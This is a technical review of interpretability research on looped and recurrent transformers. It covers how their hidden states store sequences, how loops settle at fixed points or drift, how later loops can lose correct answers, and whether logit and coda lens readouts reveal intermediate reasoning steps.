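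To test this idea, Csordás and colleagues tried to replace tokens in the stored sequence by editing the final state. One type of edit assumed that each position has its own set of directions (a subspace), and another that each pair of neighbouring tokens has one. For these edits, they trained a rotation of the state to find the subspaces and copied their contents from another run. The third edit assumed an onion. To replace token $p$ with token $r$ at position $j$, it added the difference between two learned vectors, scaled to that position:

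$$h'=h+s_j\odot(e_r-e_p),\qquad s_j=g\gamma^j+\beta j+b .$$

$\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and $g$, $\gamma$, $\beta$ and $b$ are learned for each entry of the state. The table gives the percentage of edits after which the network produced exactly the intended sequence.

| Hidden units | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One subspace per position | 0 | 0 | 1 | 18 | 91 | 100 |
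| One subspace per pair of neighbours | 1 | 1 | 54 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| Onion | 83 | 87 | 89 | 91 | 95 | 94 |

The top row is a harder test because it changes about half the positions, while the other rows change one token. But the second row also fails at 48 and 64 units, so only the onion explains how those networks work. At 128 units the evidence is mixed, and at 256 units and above linear subspaces are enough. The onion edit still works in large networks, probably because their gates also close in sequence as tokens arrive, so a scale that depends on position can approximate what they do.

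The limited size of the hidden state explains the pattern. Separate directions for 30 tokens in each of nine positions would require 270 directions, but the second-smallest network has only 64 units. An onion representation needs only 30 directions. Csordás and colleagues trained linear and nonlinear probes to read the whole sequence from this network at once, and both failed, but a probe that removed one token at a time was almost perfect. A failed probe is therefore poor evidence that a recurrent state lacks the information.

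It isn't known whether onion representations occur in language models. They suit a memory that the network reads back in a fixed order, whereas a language model may need any earlier word at any time. But a language model has far more features to store than dimensions to store them in, and a similar shortage produced the onions here. Csordás and colleagues suspect that state-space models could learn them too, but didn't test any.

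### One dictionary for all loops, or one per loop?

A looped transformer has an ordinary residual stream, so its activations have a shape that a standard sparse autoencoder can handle. However, the same layer produces a different vector in every loop. Training a separate dictionary for each loop would fit each loop best, but a researcher would then have to match features across dictionaries, as with Pythia and Mamba. A single dictionary for all loops would make the features directly comparable. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024) similarly trained one autoencoder on all layers of an ordinary transformer.

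Shared weights are a reason to use a single dictionary of features for all loops. *Cross-Loop Query Handoff* (2026) notes that in Ouro, all differences between loops come from the inputs. A direction that a layer responds to in loop 1 will therefore be processed by the same weights in loop 4, but experiments are needed to show whether the model still uses that direction there.

Probes provide some evidence that directions carry over between loops. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, trained linear probes on a version of Ouro-2.6B to pick the best of several finished answers. At layer 8, accuracy was 40% in the first loop, 56% in the second and 63% in the third, where chance was 28%. Probes trained on the last loop read the first almost as well as its own probes did, within 2 percentage points at two layers and 5 at a third, so the loops seem to use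 mostly the same direction. Probes trained on the first loop lost 11 to 21 points when Kirin applied them to the last, apparently because the signal in the first loop is faint.

If other features behave this way, one dictionary could serve all four loops, provided that it isn't trained on the first loop alone. In a model that runs for many loops, training shouldn't weight them all equally either, because the states often stop changing much and the autoencoder would then train mostly on near-copies. But Kirin's result concerns a single property, and a dictionary has thousands of features. A crosscoder would test more of them. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) describes a crosscoder as an autoencoder that shares its features across layers but has a separate encoder and decoder for each layer. With loops in place of layers, a researcher could compare a feature's direction in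 loop 1 with its direction in loop 4.

Searches of the literature up to December 2026 found no study that trains a sparse autoencoder or a transcoder on a looped language model such as Ouro or Huginn. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder but predicts a component's output from its input. The nearest studies concern the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), a 27-million-parameter puzzle solver with two recurrent modules. The fast module updates its state several times, then the slow module updates once, and this cycle repeats until the model stops.

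In *Interaction Locality in Hierarchical Recursive Reasoning*, Miyanishi and Morimura (2026) trained separate autoencoders for the fast and slow states at one chosen cycle, so they did not have to compare loops. They ranked features by how much damage ablating each one did. Ablating one feature mainly affected two corridors of a maze, and ablating another mainly affected two of the nine boxes of a Sudoku. These are selected examples. Miyanishi and Morimura caution that ablating single features may miss effects that many features produce together.

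Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, found no small set of important features. Ablating the 50 most active features lowered accuracy on Sudoku cells by 3.63 percentage points, and ablating 50 random ones lowered it by 3.40. Results on mazes were similar. In a version of HRM trained with gradients passing through more of the recurrent steps, each ablation lowered accuracy by about 29.6 points. They conclude that the computation is spread across the state, but also suggest that activity may be the wrong way to rank features.

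Reconstruction error could also explain why the two ablations lowered accuracy by nearly the same amount. Each ablation replaced the state with the autoencoder's reconstruction minus 50 features, and the baseline was the untouched model, so any reconstruction error would lower accuracy equally in both conditions, whichever features were removed. Using the full reconstruction as the baseline would separate this error from the effect of removing features. Rodrigues and Kang propose dictionaries that span several recurrent steps as future work.

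Another approach is to build the dictionary into the model. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Dense States*, trained language models with continuous thoughts in which a transcoder produces each thought $\hat z_{t+1}$ from the model's hidden vector $h_t$:

$$\hat z_{t+1}=W_{\text{skip}}h_t+W_{\text{dec}}s_t+b .$$

Only a few features are active in the vector $s_t$, and every step uses the same dictionary. On a set of school-level word problems, the model scored 40.2%, about the same as a comparable model without the sparse features (40.1%). Ablating a few of the most active features lowered accuracy by up to 16.5%, so the model uses them, although their meanings remain unknown. But removing the whole sparse part left accuracy at 35.2%, while removing the linear part $W_{\text{skip}}h_t$ reduced it to 0.3%. Most of the information in a thought therefore goes through a linear map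 that the features don't describe.

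## What does a looped transformer compute from one loop to the next?

In many looped transformers, the hidden state changes a lot in the first few loops and then hardly at all. Fixed-point analysis, which neuroscientists developed on small recurrent networks, therefore also applies to looped language models. It helps explain why some loops settle and others drift. Researchers need other experiments to find out what a model computes before it settles and whether the result is correct.

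### Each layer settles at its own point

A block that has reached a fixed point returns the state it receives, but the state still changes inside the block. Suppose the block has two layers. The first adds 3 and the second halves the result. The block's fixed point is 3, because the first layer turns 3 into 6 and the second turns 6 back into 3. Once the state reaches 3, it repeats this closed path in every loop.

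Blayney and colleagues call these separate resting points cyclic fixed points, and prove that they always accompany a fixed point of the block. If $B_2(B_1(x^*))=x^*$, then applying $B_1$ to both sides gives

$$B_1(B_2(y^*))=y^*,\qquad y^*=B_1(x^*).$$

So $y^*$, the state after the first layer, also returns to itself after a full loop. The same argument works for any number of layers.

Attention patterns must then settle too. A layer computes its pattern from its input with the same weights in every loop, so identical inputs give identical patterns. For inputs that still differ slightly, the change in the pattern $P$ between loops has an upper limit:

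$$\lVert P_t-P_{t-1}\rVert\le\frac{2LM\kappa}{\sqrt d}\,\lVert X_t-X_{t-1}\rVert .$$

$X_t$ is the layer's input at loop $t$, $M$ is an upper bound on the size of that input, $\kappa$ is the size of the combined query and key weights, $d$ is the head's width, and $L$ measures how much the softmax's output can change when its input changes.

To see which language models settle, Blayney and colleagues ran 256 GSM8K problems, with their solutions, through 128 loops of four models. They treated each layer's state at loop 128 as an approximate fixed point and measured how far the layer was from it in earlier loops. This distance is always zero at loop 128, so the useful measure is how early it becomes small. It shrank quickly in Huginn, the 770-million-parameter Parcae, and a retrofitted Llama (an ordinary model that other researchers had converted into a looped one), but Ouro's state kept drifting.

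Ouro was tested further beyond its training range than the other models. It was trained with 4 loops, Parcae with about 8, and the other two with about 32. But Parcae settled even at 16 times its usual number of loops, so running a model far past its training range doesn't always cause drift.

In models that otherwise settle, the states of a few tokens keep changing from loop to loop. The developers of Huginn had noticed that some states circle without settling or drift steadily in one direction. Blayney and colleagues found such behaviour in about 0.02% of Huginn's tokens on GSM8K, and in 0.14% when the prompt began with a long description of the assistant's personality. The exact rates depend on thresholds they chose by eye.

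### Why input injection can stabilise a loop

The update $x\to0.5x+e$, where $e$ is the input, shows what input injection does. Its fixed point is $2e$, and each loop halves the distance to it:

$$(0.5x+e)-2e=0.5\,(x-2e).$$

After eight loops, the distance is 1/256 of its initial value, so the starting state has little effect by then. The input determines where the loop settles, which is 2 for $e=1$ and 6 for $e=3$.

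A loop that receives its input only at the start can't easily both retain that input and damp disturbances. The update $x\to0.5x$ damps disturbances, but it always settles at 0, so the input is lost. The update $x\to x$ preserves the input but also every disturbance.

Labovich (2026), in *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers*, proves a more general version. Without injection, a smooth looped network has only isolated fixed points for almost all possible weights. The weights alone determine where these points are, so the input can only affect which one the network reaches. If the state converges to an attracting point, the effect of small changes in the input also shrinks exponentially, which makes it hard for the network to learn to reach the right point. Labovich also trained small looped transformers to compute running sums on 32-bit sequences and tested them on 512-bit sequences.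 Every version without injection scored 0%. On chess and Sudoku, where the input size is fixed, versions without injection had some success but performed far worse than the best models with it. The theorems concern what happens after many loops, so they don't rule out a model like Ouro, which normally stops after four.

For language models, Blayney and colleagues write the update as

$$x_{t+1}=Ax_t+Be+R(x_t,e).$$

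$A$ carries the old state forward, $B$ brings the input in, and $R$ contains everything nonlinear. Without injection, $A$ is the identity matrix, whose spectral radius is 1. With injection, the measured spectral radius of $A$ was 0.48 in the retrofitted Llama, 0.45 and 0.52 in two other retrofitted models, and 0.24 in Huginn. In a wide model, standard random initialization already makes the radius less than 1, and training evidently didn't raise it above 1.

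The equation doesn't strictly apply to Huginn or Ouro, because both normalise the residual stream, so Huginn's value of 0.24 is weak evidence about its stability. Even for the retrofitted models, the calculation ignores $R$, so a spectral radius of $A$ below 1 doesn't guarantee that the full loop converges.

Two experiments provide more direct evidence. In one, Blayney and colleagues replaced $A$ with a single number in a 140-million-parameter Parcae and trained a separate model for each of several values. With $A$ set to 0.25, the model could still predict text when run well past 16 loops, the maximum in training. The model's state kept growing and its predictions got worse when $A$ was set to 1.

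The other experiment used untrained 12-layer models with different kinds of normalisation. None was stable without injection. Most were stable with it, but Ouro's kind was not. In one design without injection, the state grew so large that each update barely changed its direction, so the model appeared to converge when judged by the angle between successive states. Tests for convergence should therefore measure the distance between states as well as the angle.

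### What keeps extra loops usable

Drift doesn't always ruin a model's answers. In *Agreement Rather Than Normalisation Keeps Depth Reusable in Looped Language Models*, Viakhirev, Borodin and colleagues (2026) tested Ouro-2.6B on evaluating logical circuits, a task with two possible answers. It scored 64.2% at its usual four loops and still scored 58.3% at 32.

Ouro normalises its state at the end of every loop, which might be what limits the damage. When Viakhirev and colleagues removed this step from all loops but the last, accuracy fell to 5.8% at three loops and to zero at four. A score below 50% means the model had stopped giving either of the two permitted answers. The accuracy did not fall because the state grew, since the state's size never much exceeded twice its value after one loop.

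Viakhirev and colleagues tested whether looped models need this normalisation by training small models from scratch, 16 with it and 16 without it on each of two tasks. The models without it never did worse, and they did better when run for more or fewer loops than in training. A model therefore needs to run with the same kind of loop it trained with, but that loop need not include the normalisation. An ablation of any component can show that a trained model depends on it, but not that the design needs it.

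### Stages that repeat in every loop

The layers of an ordinary transformer tend to work in stages. Some layers, often early ones, mix information between tokens, middle layers build representations that are useful for classification, and late layers refine the prediction of the next token. Blayney and colleagues looked for these stages inside the loop by measuring how widely each layer spreads its attention, how well a linear probe answers multiple-choice science questions from its output, and how often the logit lens gives the right answer.

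In most of the models, each loop went through stages like those of a whole ordinary transformer. Ouro's attention followed the profile of the Llama family, although Ouro was trained as a looped model from the start. Parcae resembled a control model that had the same architecture but ran its block only once. In the retrofitted models, the prelude and coda handled the first and last stages while the loop repeated the middle ones, which is less surprising because those models inherited their layers from ordinary transformers.

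Huginn was the exception, spreading its attention in a way that matched no ordinary transformer Blayney and colleagues knew of. They attribute this to its normalisation after every layer, which prevents the few extremely large activations that usually drive the stages. Ablating the MLP that creates such activations also made a model's stages deviate from the usual pattern, which supports this explanation.

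Ouro has no coda, so each loop ends with a state that is close to a prediction, and the first layers of the next loop have to convert it back into an internal state. Accuracy with the logit lens therefore falls and rises again within each later loop. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* describes this as decoding and re-encoding. Huginn instead passes its internal state directly to the next loop. When Ouro runs for many more loops than in training, its stages gradually change, while those of the retrofitted Llama stay the same.

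Later loops can still add something when they repeat the same stages. In Huginn, the probe's accuracy rose sharply over about the first ten loops, then levelled off, so the same sequence of layers was improving the content of the state.

### How far each loop advances

Similarity between loops is weak evidence about what a model computes, because loops are necessarily similar once the state has settled. Zhang and colleagues prove that even the Jacobian is the same in every loop after that point. To study the earlier loops, they measure convergence time, the first loop after which the decoded answer at a given position no longer changes.

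In a looped transformer that multiplied $n$ permutations, the correct answers spread along the sequence at a constant speed, which was determined by the number of loops used in training. Convergence time therefore grew linearly with the length of the sequence. It would have been the same at every length if the model had found the results for all positions at once, and would have grown with the logarithm of the length if the model had combined neighbouring products in pairs.

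| Loops in training | Positions solved per loop |
|---|---|
| $2n$ | 0.51 |
| $n$ | 1.00 |
| $n/2$ | 2.00 |
| $n/4$ | 4.00 |

The models thus learned to work only about as fast as training required. One exception was the task of tracking whether a count was odd or even, where models always solved at least one position per loop, presumably because combining several steps was easy.

Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Loop*, found a similar adjustment in a different task. A model reads the links of a 16-node cycle in random order and must report the node a given number of steps from a starting point. When the target was eight steps away, linear probes showed the intermediate nodes appearing one after another. A model with 16 loops took about one step per loop in two of three training runs and finished by loop 12. A model with four loops took several steps per loop.

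An ordinary transformer of the same depth could also learn the task. At the learning rate that suited a four-layer model looped eight times, that model succeeded in all five runs and the ordinary 32-layer model in none. At a lower rate, the ordinary model succeeded in four of five. On four-step problems, its intermediate nodes then became readable abruptly, and only between layers 26 and 30. Looping therefore seems to favour a gradual solution.

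Sesodia and colleagues also copied in the state from a run with a different starting node. When they copied it after the second loop, two of three models gave the other run's answer every time. The third did so only when the state was copied from the sixth loop on. These results fit a model that continues from whatever node its state holds, but the copied state could also carry other information about the answer. In a stricter test, they copied the state from a run with different links, so that the right continuation would combine both cycles. Only one of five models passed.

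### How the same weights do different work

In small models that follow links in a graph, Wu and colleagues tested how much the state entering a loop controls what the loop does. After six loops, they applied a linear map to the state and ran one extra loop with the original weights. One map made the model move one node forward in 99.6% of cases, compared with 48.2% without a map. Another map made it move two nodes forward in 98.2% of cases.

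The map acts on each token separately, so the frozen block has to look up the next node. As in their experiment with Ouro and the handed-over letter, part of the effect came through attention. Copying only the attention patterns from runs with the one-node map raised accuracy from 39.2% to 61.6%, averaged over three models. When the one-node map was applied before every extra loop, its effect weakened, and accuracy had fallen to 56.3% by the third extra loop.

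In *Beyond the Training Horizon*, Liang, Jin and Pan (2026) trained models on inputs of up to 12 tokens, each giving a starting entity and a list of relations to follow. In one model, the current entity stays at the final position, and each loop applies the next relation to it. Each relation's state contains a direction that indicates whether the model has already used that relation, and the model uses this signal to track its progress through the list without outside help.

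Liang and colleagues tested this direction at position 14 of longer inputs. Replacing the relation's state with its state from two loops later, after the model had already used the relation, cut accuracy on that step to 9.4%. Adding the direction back restored accuracy to 93.8%, while a random direction of the same length had no effect. They had calculated the direction from positions 5 to 11, so the same signal works beyond training lengths.

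A second model solved the same task by a different mechanism. Each result appears at the position of its own relation, and the next position reads it. The two models differ in input injection, normalisation and several other ways, so comparing them doesn't show which difference led to the different mechanisms. In both models, the signals weakened on very long chains, and the models rarely corrected errors. They could also reach the right answer through shortcuts in some tasks, so success on longer inputs doesn't prove that a model followed every step.

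### When later loops undo a correct answer

Overthinking is a loss of accuracy when a network runs for too long. In *Learning to Compute Is Not Learning to Retain or Reuse*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) separate three abilities that overthinking can involve: computing an answer, keeping it, and using it in later steps. Their small looped transformers read the rules of a simple machine and a list of 32 inputs, and had to give the machine's final state and output. Models trained only on this final answer were always right at loop 32, but their accuracy fell to 60.8% at loop 33 and 22.3% at loop 64.

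The computation itself was not at fault. The answer for position $k$ first appeared at loop $k$. Zhou and colleagues copied the state at position 8 and loop 8 from one run to another, using 237 pairs of runs where this should change the later answers. In all ten models and every pair, the run that received the state then matched the source run exactly for the remaining 24 steps. This is much stronger evidence that a state drives later steps than the copying experiment on the 16-node cycle provided.

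The models lost their answers because training had never required them to keep any. When each training example instead tested one random position, still at the last loop, a model had to keep early answers until that loop, and accuracy at loop 64 rose to 99.8%. Varying the number of training loops while keeping the average the same also raised accuracy at loop 64, from 30.0% to 85.6%.

But a preserved answer isn't necessarily ready for later steps to use. In the models that kept 99.8%, Zhou and colleagues froze each position's state as soon as its answer appeared. Final accuracy fell to 4.1%, whereas freezing the states four loops later did no harm. Similarly, another group's recurrent maze solver solved none of 32 mazes when its states were frozen as the answers appeared, and all 32 when they were frozen four steps later. Finding the right answer with a probe or logit lens therefore doesn't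 show that a position has finished computing.

Later loops can overwrite correct intermediate results, which Li, Muhtar and colleagues (2026) call latent overthinking in *Scaling to Tens of Thousands of Test-Time Iterations with Loop-Native Attention Residuals*. They studied the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), a 7-million-parameter puzzle solver that applies a two-layer network repeatedly. On very hard Sudokus, its accuracy peaked at 62.2% after 18 updates and fell to 58.1% after 72. Between updates 36 and 72, it changed 20.9% of its correct cells to a wrong digit at least once.

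TRM had already solved some of these puzzles completely. Within five updates of a solution, its state was changing by only 3% per update, but the rate then rose to 10% and stayed there. After 36 more updates, TRM had lost 19.7% of the solutions. A brief slowdown in the state's changes is therefore not a safe signal to stop analysing a run. This copy of TRM was weaker than the published model, which solves about 75% of such puzzles, so the exact rates may not hold for the published model.

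Li and colleagues changed how one loop's result enters the next. If $z_t$ is the block's new output, their model, InfiLoop, uses

$$h_t=h_{t-1}+\gamma_t\,(z_t-h_{t-1}).$$

TRM in effect always has $\gamma_t=1$, so the new output replaces the old state. InfiLoop learns to compute $\gamma_t$, a value between 0 and 1, from the outputs so far. Its state takes in the output that completes a puzzle and then almost stops changing. Every puzzle it solved in the comparison was still solved 36 updates later.

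Once a looped transformer has solved a Sudoku, it should stay at a fixed point, where further loops leave its state unchanged. *LSTM-UT and Bounded Gated Memory for Looped Transformers* (2026) points out that a fixed point is the wrong target for a model that simulates a cellular automaton, a grid whose cells keep changing by the same rule. Each loop has to produce the next state of the grid.

### Settling on a wrong answer

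The training method for the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), the puzzle solver with a fast and a slow module, assumes that the model reaches a fixed point. HRM's designers use the mathematics of fixed points to justify sending gradients back through only the last updates. *Less is More* (2025), the paper that introduced TRM, objects that HRM is not guaranteed to have reached a fixed point by those updates.

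Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, found that the assumption fails on very easy Sudokus, where HRM remained stable only about 75% of the time and sometimes failed with a single empty cell. On very hard Sudokus, it kept a correct solution once it had found it. They attribute the failures to HRM's training, which included only very hard puzzles and so gave it little practice with nearly finished ones. When they added partly solved copies of the training puzzles, these failures disappeared, and accuracy on the hard test rose from 55.0% to 59.9%.

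On the hard puzzles that HRM fails, the state sometimes wanders without settling and sometimes converges to a fixed point whose output is wrong. Ren and Liu mapped the region around one such point and found two attractors, one correct and one false, with a clear border between them. A state that started nearer the false attractor stayed there for many updates or permanently.

To see why HRM stays at the false attractor, Ren and Liu counted the repeated digits in each row, column and box of the puzzle. The count was lower at the false attractor than just around it, so a path from there to the correct solution must first raise the count. This resembles an optimiser stuck in a local minimum, though they don't claim that HRM minimises this count.

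Changing the starting conditions can get the model out of such traps. Ren and Liu swapped the digits of each puzzle in nine ways, which leaves its logic unchanged, and took a vote among the answers. This raised accuracy from 55.0% to 73.2%, and also using the added training puzzles and ten saved versions of the model raised it to 96.9%. So although injection makes the fixed points depend on the input, a single input can still have several fixed points.

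Ren and Liu conclude that HRM guesses more than it reasons, because on a single puzzle the error usually stays flat for many updates and then drops to zero. Rodrigues and Kang describe the same model as gradually refining a solution. Part of the disagreement comes from averaging over many puzzles, which turns sudden drops at different times into a smooth curve. A hidden state can also change in useful ways before the output reflects them, so a flat error doesn't prove that the updates are doing nothing.

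Rodrigues and Kang also tested how HRM divides its work between the two modules. On Sudoku, the slow module's state held the developing solution, and freezing the fast one had a negligible effect. On mazes, copying in the fast module's state from another maze destroyed 43% to 56% of the valid paths from the fifth step on, while copying in the slow one had little effect until the last step. The modules therefore don't have fixed roles. A transformer with only one recurrent state also did slightly better than HRM on Sudoku.

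Stability tests can't detect a wrong answer, because they only check whether the state stays put. A test along one direction can also miss drift along another. *When Recursive Models Finish Computing* (2026) reports that completed states in recursive puzzle solvers damp small changes along the direction in which the state is moving, but that in a version built with MLPs, changes along the most unstable direction persisted.

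Looped language models can also converge to a wrong answer. *A Tilted Bowl Is Not a Slippery Slope* (2026) examines Huginn and a retrofitted OLMo-2 with weights compressed to lower precision. The loop still converged even when accuracy had collapsed. When the second half of the loops used the original weights instead, accuracy recovered to between 37% and 46%, about the level of the uncompressed models (41% to 42%). The state halfway through was therefore still good enough to produce the right answer, but continuing with the compressed weights led to a stable wrong one.

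## Can a looped transformer's intermediate states be read as reasoning steps?

In small looped transformers trained on tasks with known steps, researchers can often read those steps from the states between loops. In Huginn, a full language model, they have mostly found changing predictions of the final answer and little sign of intermediate results. A readable state counts as a reasoning step only if it also affects what the model computes next, and testing this requires intervening on the state.

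### Two ways to decode a state

The logit lens normalises a state $s$ and multiplies it by the output matrix $W_U$. If the model has a coda $C$, researchers can also pass the state through the coda first. Lu and colleagues call this the coda lens in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*:

$$z_{\text{logit}}=\mathrm{Norm}(s)\,W_U,\qquad z_{\text{coda}}=\mathrm{Norm}\big(C(\mathrm{Norm}(s))\big)\,W_U .$$

The logit lens and the coda lens can disagree because training fits the output matrix to the coda's output, which may have a different format from the states inside the loop. Suppose the output matrix maps the first axis to the token "6" and the second to "the", and the coda swaps the axes. The logit lens then decodes the state (0.1, 0.9) as "the", while the coda lens decodes it as "6".

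Something similar happens in Huginn. For one arithmetic question, the logit lens decoded the state after the fourth and last layer of the shared block as "inc", "unity" and "friendships", while the coda lens decoded the same state as the digits 6, 5, 1, 7 and 2. After the first layer, the logit lens gave mostly digits and the coda lens gave words such as "answer" and "clarification". A chart of all the layers therefore jumps up and down within every loop. These jumps may reflect changes in format rather than in what the model has worked out.

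In normal use the coda receives only the fourth layer's output, so the coda lens is most trustworthy there. But the coda's own layers could compute part of the answer. Ouro has no coda, so the logit lens at the end of a loop is the model's normal output layer.

### One sum, two trajectories

Take the sum 2 × 3 + 1, with the intermediate result 6 and the final result 7. A rank trajectory follows the position of each token in the lens's list from loop to loop, with 1 for the top token. These ranks are invented to show two possible patterns:

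| Loop | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step by step: rank of "6" | 5,000 | 50 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 9 |
| Step by step: rank of "7" | 5,000 | 800 | 40 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Together: rank of "6" | 5,000 | 300 | 20 | 8 | 5 | 5 |
| Together: rank of "7" | 5,000 | 200 | 9 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

In the first pattern, 6 reaches the top before 7 does. In the second, both improve together, as they would if the model were just narrowing its prediction to a digit. The second pattern doesn't rule out a step-by-step calculation, because the model might represent the 6 in a form the lens can't decode or finish both steps within one loop.

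The first pattern also doesn't prove that the model uses the 6. A researcher could test this by copying in the state from 2 × 4 − 3 at the loop where the intermediate result ranks first. The model should answer 9 if that state carries the intermediate 8 and the model goes on to add 1, but 5 if the state already carries the final result of 2 × 4 − 3.

### Little sign of intermediate results in Huginn

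Lu and colleagues gave Huginn 2,000 questions of this kind, each with three one-digit numbers, and instructed it to answer straight away. With 16 loops, it got only 19% right. For the rank trajectories, they kept 67 correctly answered questions in which the intermediate and final results were different single digits. They applied the logit lens after the third layer and the coda lens after the fourth, where each lens gave the most sensible tokens.

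With both lenses, the two results rose up the list together in the early loops, without the delay expected from a step-by-step calculation. Lu and colleagues describe the final result as consistently ahead, but also report that the two swapped places around loop 6 in most examples, and don't explain why. They conclude that there is little evidence of a latent chain of thought, although one might exist in a form their tools can't detect.

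The comparison token was "the", which is a weak baseline. The examples in the prompt all had one-digit answers, so any digit should rise in rank. Using an unrelated digit instead would have shown whether the intermediate result rose more than other digits did.

More loops barely improved Huginn's accuracy on GSM8K when it answered without written reasoning. Accuracy rose from 3.11% at 4 loops to 4.93% at 32 and got no higher with up to 256. With written reasoning and 64 loops, Huginn scored 24.87% under strict marking and 38.13% under flexible marking, so the computation in its loops did not replace written steps on these problems.

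### Why later studies find more

*Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (Cui and Ye, 2026) applied the coda lens to Huginn after each of 30 loops on 260 four-choice questions. Probability was spread across the options at first, then concentrated on one. In 32% of cases, the model later switched to another option, with each of the two leading for at least three loops. For example, when asked what starfish are, it first favoured "fish" and then changed to "echinoderm". Huginn's decoded answers also changed from wrong to right in a five-week project published by BlueDot Impact.

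Cui and Ye call the coda lens an exact readout because Huginn was trained with varying numbers of loops and would give the decoded answer if it stopped at that loop. This is a fair claim about the output, but the lens doesn't show what later loops use from the state, and Cui and Ye didn't intervene on any states.

Some of their figures also need correcting. In 72% of switches, the abandoned option was the wrong option most similar to the question. They compare this with a chance rate of 25%, but their percentages for the three wrong options add up to 100, so chance is a third. They also say that implausible wrong options shorten the exploration phase by 54%, but they measured plausible ones lengthening it by 54%. The reduction would then be about 35%. Only 52% of switches led to the right answer.

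Differences in task and in the tokens tracked are enough to explain why the two studies disagree. Both teams decoded the same model through the same coda, but Lu and colleagues tracked an intermediate result, whereas Cui and Ye tracked candidates for the final answer. A model can revise its guess at the final answer many times without ever representing an intermediate result.

Differences in model and readout matter more when comparing Huginn with the small models of Sesodia and colleagues, which follow links around a cycle of 16 nodes. In one of these models, the logit lens gave the next node on the path after each loop, with a probability rising from 0.53 at the fourth node to 1.00 at the seventh. But the lens tracked every node in only one training run for each loop count, while linear probes found the nodes in most runs. Probes could also read a node for about two loops after the model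 had passed it, even though the output layer gave passed nodes a probability of at most 0.10. A logit lens can therefore miss information that is there, and Lu and colleagues may have missed some in Huginn because they trained no probes.

Sesodia and colleagues suggest that training is the other part of the explanation. Their models trained with a fixed loop count and could adapt their pace to it, whereas Huginn trained with a varying count, and gradients passed back through only its last eight loops. The node task also had a correct answer at every step, unlike ordinary text. *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (2026) likewise warns that next-token prediction doesn't supervise latent steps, so they may be hard to learn from pretraining alone.

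Developers can train a looped transformer to have readable intermediate steps. *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* (2026) uses the output layer during training to match each block of latent states to one written reasoning step. When answering a question, the model works from the latent states without decoding them. The training makes the steps readable, but it doesn't guarantee that the answer depends on the part of the state that decodes into words.

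### Readable, but not usable

Questions that combine two facts are the clearest cases where a model fails to use a readable result. In "the spouse of the performer of *Imagine*", John Lennon is the bridge between the two facts. Kohli and colleagues applied the logit lens to a four-layer model that looped twice, throughout its training, and compared it with an ordinary eight-layer transformer. The models learned 40,000 single facts, 5% of which never appeared in any combined question during training.

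The looped model first memorised answers, and the bridge could not yet be read reliably. Later the bridge became readable, and the model could answer new combinations of facts it had already seen in other combinations. It could combine the remaining 5% of facts only much later. The ordinary transformer never learned to do this, although the lens could recover the bridge for those facts too. The transformer identified John Lennon in its early layers, but training had not led it to store the second fact in the later layers, where it was needed.

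Looping makes the same stored facts available in every pass, but a model may still fail to combine them. In *DiscoLoop*, Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a two-loop model on two separate sets of 500 entities. The training data included single facts about both sets, but combined questions only about the first. After the first loop, the logit lens gave the correct bridge entity a probability of essentially 1 in both sets. Yet the model correctly answered only 71.1% of new combined questions about the first set and 8.3% about the second.

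The cause seems to be a mismatch of format. The first loop receives clean token embeddings, while the second receives the first loop's output. The cosine similarity between that output and the bridge's embedding was only 0.33 for the first set and 0.27 for the second. The lens still works because the right token only has to score higher than the others, whereas the next loop has to use the whole vector.

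To test this, Fu and colleagues mixed the embedding of the top decoded token into the state between the loops, without retraining:

$$h\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,h+\alpha\,\mathrm{Norm}(e_{\text{top}}).$$

With $\alpha=0.1$, accuracy on the second set rose to 25.9%, and with $\alpha$ around 0.5 it approached 100% on both sets. The second loop could therefore retrieve the second fact when the bridge was in a familiar form. Because the mixing strengthens the bridge and weakens everything else in the state, the experiment doesn't show whether the low accuracy came from a faint bridge signal or from interference.

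### Is a sudden answer an event in the computation?

The right answer's rank can jump even when the state changes smoothly. If the answer's lead over its best competitor goes from −1.5 to −0.5 to 0.5 over successive loops, the answer moves into first place at the last of these loops, even though its lead rose by the same amount each time.

Lam-Muir (2026), in *The Ignition Is Real, and It Lives at the Readout*, looked for such an effect in a 30-million-parameter model retrained from Kohli and colleagues' recipe. On 340 new questions, the median loop at which the right answer reached first place rose from 1 for single facts to 4 for chains of ten. The gap between the top two tokens typically changed by 5.8 to 8.0 logits in that loop and by 0.2 or less in other loops. For a stricter comparison, Lam-Muir took 71 steps that started about equally close to the threshold but didn't cross it. In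 96% of cases, the jump was larger than 90% of those steps, so the ranking alone doesn't create the suddenness.

Evidence from the state itself is more mixed. Its direction changed more sharply in that loop than before, then almost stopped changing. When measured on the normalised state, which is what the output matrix receives, the change fell just short of the threshold Lam-Muir had set in advance. Lam-Muir also withdrew an earlier claim that the state slows down when the answer appears, because the apparent slowdown came from changes in the state's length.

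The intermediate entities never became readable through the output layer in this model, unlike in Kohli's and Fu's models. The difference may come from training, or from token position, since both teams read the intermediate entity at the first relation in the question. Lam-Muir didn't test whether the model uses the sudden change, and compared two training runs that started from the same random seed.

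### What a normalised readout cannot show

In Lam-Muir's model, about 96% of the squared movement after the answer appeared was along the state's own direction. This movement changed the vector's length, and normalisation removes that change before the output layer. Sharma and Vu (2026), in *Dense Supervision Is Not Enough*, call this a readout blind spot and show that it affects training as well as interpretation.

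If the readout gives the same result for $H$ and any positive multiple of it, the loss $\mathcal L(e^tH)$ is constant in $t$. Its derivative at $t=0$ is therefore zero:

$$\langle\nabla_H\mathcal L,\,H\rangle=0 .$$

The loss at that loop doesn't directly constrain the state's length, even if training applies a loss at every loop (dense supervision). The length still affects the next loop, which adds its update to the full state. An update of length 1 at right angles to the state turns it by 45 degrees if the state has length 1, but by only about 0.6 degrees if it has length 100.

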